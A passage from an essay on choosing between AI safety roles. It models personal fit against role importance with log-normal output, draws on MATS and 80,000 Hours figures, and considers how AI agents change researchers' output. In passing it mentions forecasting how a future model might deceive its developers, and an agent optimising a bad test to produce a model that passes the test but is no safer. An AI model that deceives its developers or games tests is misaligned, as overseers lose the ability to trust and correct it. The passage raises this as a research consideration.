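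OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities.

### Do AI tools help weaker or stronger workers more?

The best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps in output between people comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in 2023 that an AI assistant that suggested replies raised problems solved per hour by 14% on average. New and less skilled staff gained 34%, while the most skilled gained almost nothing. If a novice had solved two problems an hour and an expert three, these gains would have shrunk the expert's lead from 50% to about 12%.

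The assistant had learned from past conversations, so it could pass the best workers' methods on to everyone else. This works when the same problems recur, but a safety researcher working on a new question has no such record of good answers.

MATS's taste test gives weak evidence of a similar effect in research. The 24 applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI tools on the test averaged 64.2 points, compared with 64.4 for applicants who exceeded expectations and 53.2 for those who met them. AI help may have raised ordinary applicants' scores to the level of the best, though some of the 24 may have been strong anyway.

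Other evidence suggests that people who use AI get ahead of those who don't. In a *Nature* study of 41 million papers, described by Musser (2026) in *Risky Business*, James Evans and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as other scientists and advanced faster in their careers. But scientists with more money, larger groups or more ambition may also adopt new tools sooner, so AI may not have caused much of that gap. Most of the AI used in such a large set of papers was probably software for analysing results, not agents that run experiments. Evans and his colleagues also found that AI drew research towards established fields, so the extra papers may not include many new ideas.

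OpenAI researchers differ more in how much they use AI agents than scientists usually differ in output. By August 2026, the median person in OpenAI's research organisation used over $600 of agent work a day at list prices, while the person at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. If usage follows a log-normal distribution, these figures imply a σ of about 1.9, and the top 10% of users would account for roughly three-quarters of the total. Among physicists with long careers, the top 10% wrote 24% of the papers.

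Usage measures spending, though, and someone can spend $7,000 a day on experiments that nobody needed. OpenAI also counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers, and they may have different uses for agents. Many of the lighter users may have started later. At the growth rate Emberson measured in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a person who uses a twelfth as much as a colleague is only about three and a half months behind. By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000.

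### Cheap ideas and scarce judgment

Agents could widen or narrow the gaps between researchers, depending on whether anyone can measure which ideas work. Suppose the value of research ideas follows a log-normal distribution with a σ of 1, and two researchers each pursue one idea. The first researcher's judgments of ideas correlate at 0.3 with their true value, as the first round of TASTE suggests for a typical judge, and the second's correlate at 0.6. The table gives the typical value of the idea each would pick, with the median idea worth 1.

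| How they choose | Typical judge | Better judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By judgment, from 4 ideas | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| By judgment, from 150 ideas | 2.2 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| By accurately testing all 150 | 14 | 14 | 1 |

When agents supply 150 ideas instead of four, the researcher with better judgment has a larger lead over the other, because there are more excellent ideas to find and more mediocre ones to mistake for them. If agents can also test every idea accurately, both researchers find the best one, and better judgment gives no advantage.

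Chen and colleagues' experiment is close to the last row. Attempts to forecast how a future model might deceive its developers are closer to the second row, because nobody can check the answers yet. Most work lies between the two. People still have to decide which tests are worth passing, because an agent that optimises for a bad test will produce a model that does well on the test but is no safer.

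The economic model in *AI in Science* assumes that human judgment is indispensable for weighing trade-offs and for explaining surprising results where data are sparse. But Baig and colleagues think future AI models could close the gap with human judges on their benchmark. If that happened, agents would supply judgment as well as ideas, and differences between researchers would shrink even on problems without good tests.

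### What would change for engineers

An engineer's advantage lasts only if it is in work that agents can't yet do. Suppose two engineers each need 10 hours to design a tool, but the first writes the code in 10 hours and the second in 20. The first is then 1.5 times as fast overall. If agents take over the coding and neither engineer spends any time on it, the two become equally fast. But if both had needed 10 hours for the code and the second had needed 20 for the design, the same agents would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 2.

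A fit of about 2 based on speed at timed coding tasks is therefore becoming less secure. An engineer could gain from being good at deciding what to build or at spotting the mistake in an agent's plausible answer, or from working on the difficult systems where agents still fail three times in four.

Engineers who help other people with their tools may lose some of their work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions and went back to improving the systems themselves.

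### What would change for researchers

For faults that have good tests, an average researcher now has to compare herself with AI agents as well as with the next applicant. If five agents would have found an equally good method for $960, she adds little by finding it. Her fit is still 1, because she is as good as her colleagues, but the role has become less important.

Where good tests don't exist, the risk is that the best judges increase their lead in output, leaving the median researcher further below the mean. For example, raising σ from the physicists' 0.57 to 1 would lower the median researcher's output from 0.85 of the mean to 0.61. If the woman with two offers would be a median researcher and her fit in operations would be 1.9, that change would raise her break-even ratio from 2.2 to 3.1.

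The ratio could also fall a little. If agents made everyone equally good at four of Shockley's eight hurdles, such as writing up results and making revisions for a journal, σ would drop to 0.4 and the ratio to about 2.1. All these figures depend on the unchecked assumption that AI does not change how much operations managers differ.

She can get some evidence about her judgment without taking the job. She could spend a few weeks directing agents on a safety question that has no benchmark, then ask several researchers to assess the result separately. If each researcher's opinion correlates at 0.3 with the quality of the work, the average of five independent opinions would correlate at nearly 0.6.

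## When is excelling in a less important role worth more than being average in a more important one?

The woman with two offers has only evidence of her personal fit for each role, such as her past work or an employer's opinion of her. Dividing one fit by the other to get the break-even ratio, as we have done so far, assumes she knows both. To use the ratio, she has to turn her evidence into expected output.

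### From evidence to expected output

If output in a role is log-normal, three numbers are enough to estimate how a candidate's expected output compares with the average. σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. z is how many standard deviations above the average candidate she looks on the evidence, so someone who looks better than 90% of candidates has a z of 1.28. r is the correlation between that evidence and the logarithm of output.

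Suppose σ is 1, r is 0.5 and z is 1.28. The calculation has four steps:

1. Evidence is imperfect, so multiply z by r. She should expect to be only 0.64 standard deviations above the middle, at about the 74th percentile.
2. Multiply by σ and undo the logarithm. Her typical output is exp(0.64), or 1.9 times the median person's.
3. Allow for luck. Her output could still turn out much higher or lower, and in a log-normal distribution the high results add more than the low ones take away. This raises her expected output by a factor of exp(σ²(1 − r²)/2), here 1.45, to 2.8 times the median.
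4. Divide by the mean output of all candidates, which is exp(σ²/2), or 1.65 times the median. The result is a fit of about 1.7.

In symbols, the four steps reduce to

personal fit = exp(rσz − r²σ²/2)

If r is 0, as in a lottery, everyone has a fit of 1. If r is 1, the formula gives her true output as a multiple of the mean.

Now suppose rσ is the same in the more important role, A, and the less important one, B. The last term cancels when we divide the two fits, which leaves

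break-even ratio = exp(rσ(z_B − z_A))

The table compares how someone who looks excellent in role B would do there with how she would do in role A if she looked like the median candidate.

| How she looks in role B | rσ = 0.25 | rσ = 0.5 | rσ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 90th percentile | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 95th percentile | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 99th percentile | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10.2 |

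At the 90th percentile with rσ at 0.5, role A has to be 1.9 times as important before she should prefer it.

The break-even ratio depends on r and σ only through their product, so halving the accuracy of the prediction has the same effect as halving the inequality of output. Either one reduces the ratio to its square root, which is why 10.2 becomes 3.2.

If "average" in role A means matching the mean instead of the median, the ratios are lower. At the 90th percentile they are 1.7 when rσ is 0.5 and 2.2 when it is 1. However unequal the field is, the expected output of someone who looks better than 90% of candidates is at most about 2.3 times the mean. This is because, as a field becomes extremely unequal, the output of a few people above her raises the mean faster than her own expected output grows.

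### How good is the evidence?

80,000 Hours lists how well various hiring methods predict job performance. The next table combines some of those correlations with a σ of 0.87, the spread of career citations among long-career physicists, and again compares the 90th percentile with the median. The figure for ten years of output comes from the scientists Kwiek and Szymula followed.

| Evidence | r | Break-even ratio |
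|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| Graded work sample | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Ten years of research output | 0.76 | 2.3 |
| Perfect foresight | 1 | 3.0 |

These ratios are rough because the hiring studies measured ordinary job performance over a couple of years, not the logarithm of a career's output. 80,000 Hours expects longer-term predictions to be even less accurate, so most of the ratios are probably too high.

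Among people who have already passed a selection process, r can be very low. In MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research, Brass and Akabas (2025) found that nothing they measured about applicants predicted performance in the programme or later research effort. In AI safety, the correlations between applications and mentors' ratings at MATS ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. MATS concluded that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth is largely guesswork. An applicant should therefore hesitate to conclude that she is at the 95th percentile rather than the 85th.

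With evidence as good as a structured interview, σ would have to be about 2.4 for rσ to reach 1. The estimates for researchers, programmers and ordinary jobs are all much lower. The last column of the first table is therefore of little use to someone choosing between AI safety jobs, and the other two columns are more realistic.

People can also easily discount a prediction twice, or not at all. "I would be in the top 10%" can mean "I look better than 90% of the other candidates" or "I still expect to be in the top 10% after allowing for how unreliable the evidence is." The formula assumes the first, weaker claim. With r at 0.42, someone who looks better than 90% of candidates should expect to be at about the 70th percentile. To expect the 90th, they would have to look better than all but one in 900 candidates.

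### Testing 80,000 Hours' numbers

In its example of a break-even ratio of 2, 80,000 Hours assumed that the top 30% in a job produce twice the average. In a log-normal distribution, this is true when σ is about 0.8. The table shows what the top 30% produce in fields with measured spreads, first if people knew exactly where they would stand and then if they relied on evidence with an r of 0.42.

| Output | σ | Top 30% in fact (mean = 1) | Top 30% by prediction (mean = 1) |
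|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists' citations | 0.87 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Physicists' papers | 0.57 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Programmers' speed, lasting differences | 0.36–0.47 | 1.4–1.6 | 1.2 |

The assumption is right for citations and too high for the others, and it fails for all of them once we allow for how hard prediction is. A few people who are far ahead also raise the average for the top 30%. With σ at 0.8, someone who barely makes that group produces 1.1 times the mean.

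80,000 Hours also overstates the gain for research when it claims that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply expected output several times. Daniel and Todd put career citations at 2.1 times the median for the 80th percentile and 3.1 times for the 90th, so moving from the 80th to the 90th multiplies citations by about 1.5. Moving from the 80th to the 95th would roughly double them, and moving from the 80th to the 99th, which is at 7.5 times the median, would multiply them by 3.6.

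Heavier tails raise the value of excelling less than one might expect. Among the quantities for which Daniel and Todd give both the 80th and 90th percentiles, the 90th is at most 2.3 times the 80th, for donations by people in the effective altruism movement. For weeks on the bestseller list, it is 1.8 times. Start-up equity may be the exception, but they couldn't compare it in this way because the median founder ends up with nothing.

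According to a figure in both the old article and the current guide, taken from research on expert performance, the top 10% of people in a field make about half of the contributions and the bottom 50% make about 15%. No log-normal distribution fits both numbers exactly, but they suggest a σ between 1.0 and 1.3. Even with that much inequality, the break-even ratio for the 90th percentile against the median would be only 1.7 to 2 if the evidence were as good as a structured interview.

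The old article adds that in the most skewed fields, one can roughly ignore middling outcomes and multiply the value of outsized success by its probability. This works for founders if 1% of them hold 80% of the equity, but not for research as measured by citations, where the top tenth of outcomes supplies about a third of an average entrant's expected total. Ignoring the rest would leave out most of that total.

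80,000 Hours also argues, independently of these numbers, that personal fit also multiplies career capital, meaning the skills, reputation, contacts and money that someone can use later. Its example is Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model who used her social media following to promote nuclear energy. If excelling in operations would let the woman with two offers found an organisation in five years, the ratios above are too low. But a reputation in one kind of work may not help much in another, and 80,000 Hours doesn't usually recommend this route.

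### Average among whom?

A percentile means little until we know who else is in the group. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a student in the top 25% of her graduate school class. If about the top half of the class go on to academic jobs, she can expect to be in the top 50% of academics.

She is as good as she was before, but with σ at 0.57, the academics produce 1.43 times as much as the average for her class, so her output is 1.25 times the class mean and only 0.87 times the academics' mean. Her total impact doesn't change as long as she uses the same group to measure her fit and the role's importance. The role's importance is the value that an average person produces there, so the better colleagues raise it by the same factor of 1.43 that lowers her fit. If she looked only at her fit, she might wrongly conclude that academia suits her badly.

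It is a mistake to estimate the value of research from what a typical applicant would achieve, and then to call oneself average by comparison with the people who get hired. Those two groups can be far apart. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied in summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. If selection predicted research output with a correlation of 0.5, and σ were 0.57, the average fellow would produce about 1.7 times as much as the average applicant. With perfect selection, the figure would be 2.7.

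The groups also differ between roles. MATS's policy and strategy track made offers to 3.8% of its applicants, compared with 6.4% for the empirical research track. The lower rate doesn't show that the policy fellows are better, since the two tracks' applicants may have differed in ability.

Applicant pools can change quickly too. Kairos, which runs training programmes for people entering AI safety, received 6,000 applications for its SPAR research programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many of the additional applications seemed weaker, but the number of good ones also rose. Suppose 480 of the original 2,400 applicants were better than one applicant, and 720 of the 6,000 are. She has moved from the 80th percentile to the 88th without improving, even though 50% more people are now ahead of her.

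People also sort themselves into jobs. *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* describes workers who choose between hunting and fishing according to their skills at each. If everyone takes the job in which they are relatively better, the people in each job are better at it, on average, than a random group would be. Suppose σ is 0.5 in both jobs, the correlation between people's abilities in them is 0.5, and half of the people choose each. Average output in each job is then about 20% higher than under random assignment, so someone who is average among these colleagues would be above average in a randomly assigned group.

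*The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honore and Heckman, 1990) shows that when the logarithms of skills follow bell curves, earnings are less unequal if people choose the job that pays them most than if jobs are assigned at random. Output measured among people who chose a job may therefore understate how badly someone would do in a job that doesn't suit her.

### When the two roles differ

The short formula applies only when rσ is the same in both roles, which is unlikely for research and operations. When rσ differs, we calculate the fit for each role separately and divide one by the other. The table does this for someone who looks better than 90% of candidates in operations and like the median candidate in research.

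| | Research rσ = 0.2 | Research rσ = 0.4 | Research rσ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations rσ = 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Operations rσ = 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Operations rσ = 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Raising rσ in operations from 0.2 to 0.6 changes the answer much more than raising it in research by the same amount, because the spread matters most in the job where she would excel. More spread in research, where she would be in the middle, lowers her fit only slightly, so very unequal research output is a weak reason for a median researcher to leave.

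The two values of r will often differ as well, because people usually know more about the job they have already done. When r is close to 0, expected fit is close to 1 however good or bad the evidence looks. A newcomer who did badly on one small research project should therefore expect to be only slightly below average as a researcher.

### The value of trying a role

So far, this comparison has assumed that she chooses a role once and keeps it for her whole career. If she can leave, uncertainty about a job becomes an advantage, because she can keep a job that turns out well and quit one that doesn't. 80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* calls what she learns from a job its information value. It is highest for jobs that might be much better than her current best option, that she is unsure about, and that would show her fairly soon how good she is at them.

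We can put a rough figure on it. If a trial would raise the correlation between her evidence and her output from r₁ to r₂, the logarithm of her expected output will shift during the trial by an amount with a spread of

s = σ√(r₂² − r₁²)

With σ at 0.57, going from 0.42 to 0.7 gives an s of 0.32. If the new job and her best alternative look equally good beforehand, being able to choose after the trial raises her expected output by 13%. The gain shrinks when the choice is less close, falling to 4% if the new job looks 20% worse than the alternative and to almost nothing if it looks half as good.

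80,000 Hours points out that finding a path twice as good would justify spending up to half of a career on the search. It also suggests that some paths do 10 or 100 times as much good as others, which is more than the evidence on jobs within AI safety supports. If she produced nothing while searching, a gain of 13% would justify spending at most 12% of her remaining years on it. 80,000 Hours advises putting exploration first for 5% to 20% of a career, which is sensible for gains of between 5% and 25%.

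People give up less than this in most trials, because they do useful work during them. MATS ran its autumn 2026 programme for ten weeks and covered housing, meals and travel. Fellows who showed strong potential could then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got one.

That high acceptance rate means that getting an extension is only weak evidence that a fellow is a good researcher. Even if MATS could identify the worst fifth perfectly, an extension would raise a fellow's estimate of her own standing by only about a third of a standard deviation, while a refusal would lower it by 1.4 standard deviations. She would learn more by asking her mentor how her work compared with that of previous fellows.

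Applying for a job is a test that takes less effort. Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation over AI safety, advertised an operations job in late 2025. It expected to ask applicants for written work, interviews and possibly a work trial, and offered to pay for work samples and trials where an applicant's location allowed.

The choice depends partly on how easily someone can leave a role and return to it. 80,000 Hours warns that academia is hard to re-enter, so someone who might want an academic career should be careful about leaving to try something else. People may also stay too long in jobs that are going badly. In an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, 22,500 people who couldn't decide whether to make a change in their lives tossed a coin. Those who made an important change were later 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. The experiment measured happiness rather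 than output, though, and 80,000 Hours wouldn't be surprised if a repeat found a smaller effect.

### When the work can do harm

A log-normal distribution has no negative values, so the worst result the formula allows is achieving nothing. But policy work can do harm, for example if a careless adviser persuades a legislator to back a rule that makes a later, better one impossible.

Suppose an average adviser does 10 units of good and 6 of harm, for a net value of 4. An excellent one does twice as much good and half as much harm, for a net value of 17. Her fit, measured as a multiple of the average, is 2 if we count only the good but more than 4 if we subtract the harm. Someone slightly below average, who does 8 units of good and 9 of harm, has a net value of −1 and would do better not to take the role. Where skill prevents mistakes, fit therefore matters more than we would estimate from output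 alone, and taking an important role in which one would be mediocre is riskier.

The risk of harm also weakens the case for trials. 80,000 Hours says long shots make sense only if the losses are limited, and warns about "fragile fields" where a newcomer can easily make things worse. A beginner can abandon a failed experiment on a small model, but she can't take back a dangerous result after publishing it. In fragile fields, she should start under someone who will check her work.

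### The woman with two offers

At the beginning, her fit was 2 in operations and 1 in research. If research was 1.5 times as important, operations was the better choice by 2 to 1.5. Here is the same choice with figures that the evidence can support.

Suppose she has run operations for a few years and looks better than 90% of the candidates. Nobody has measured output in this work, so we use a σ of 0.45, which matches complex jobs such as a physician's. Her record is better evidence than an interview but weaker than a decade of results, so we set r at 0.6. Her fit is then exp(0.27 × 1.28 − 0.27²/2), or 1.36.

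In research, she looks like the median candidate. With the physicists' σ of 0.57 for papers and an r of 0.42, her fit is 0.97. Research is still 1.5 times as important as the other role, so when fit is multiplied by importance, research is the better choice, at 1.46 to 1.36.

The answer has reversed because assuming a fit of 2 in operations was too optimistic. With these values of σ and r, she could expect a fit of 2 only if she looked better than all but one in 290 candidates. The break-even ratio is now 1.4. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

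| Assumption changed | Research | Operations | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 1.36 | Research |
| Research is only 1.3 times as important | 1.26 | 1.36 | Operations |
| She looks better than 99% of operations candidates | 1.46 | 1.81 | Operations |
| Her evidence about operations is much better (r = 0.9) | 1.46 | 1.55 | Operations |
| Operations output is as equal as cooks' (σ = 0.31) | 1.46 | 1.25 | Research |
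| Research output is as unequal as citations (σ = 0.87) | 1.40 | 1.36 | Research |
| She would be average among researchers who produce 30% more than the typical candidate | 1.89 | 1.36 | Research |

The choice is most sensitive to the assumption about importance. Lowering that figure from 1.5 to just under 1.4 reverses the choice, and she has no good way to measure importance. Most of the studies are about how unequal research output is, which barely affects the result. A strong runner-up for either job could also reverse the choice. If abilities in the two jobs are correlated, she has probably underrated herself as a researcher.

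She could also try research for a year and go back to operations if it went badly. Suppose research is only 1.3 times as important, so that operations looks like the better job today, and she has 20 years of work ahead of her. Staying in operations would produce 27.3 units. A year in research would produce about 0.1 units less than a year in operations, but if it raised r from 0.42 to 0.7, she could expect 29.5 units over the 20 years. Research careers take a long time to judge, so one year may not raise r that far, but if r rose only to 0.5, she could still expect 27.9 units.

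These totals depend on a similar operations job being open to her a year later and on every year of work mattering equally. If only the next five years mattered, the trial would still be worthwhile if research were 1.3 times as important as operations and r rose to 0.7. If the two jobs were equally important, the trial's gains would roughly equal its losses over 20 years, but over five years she should stay in operations.
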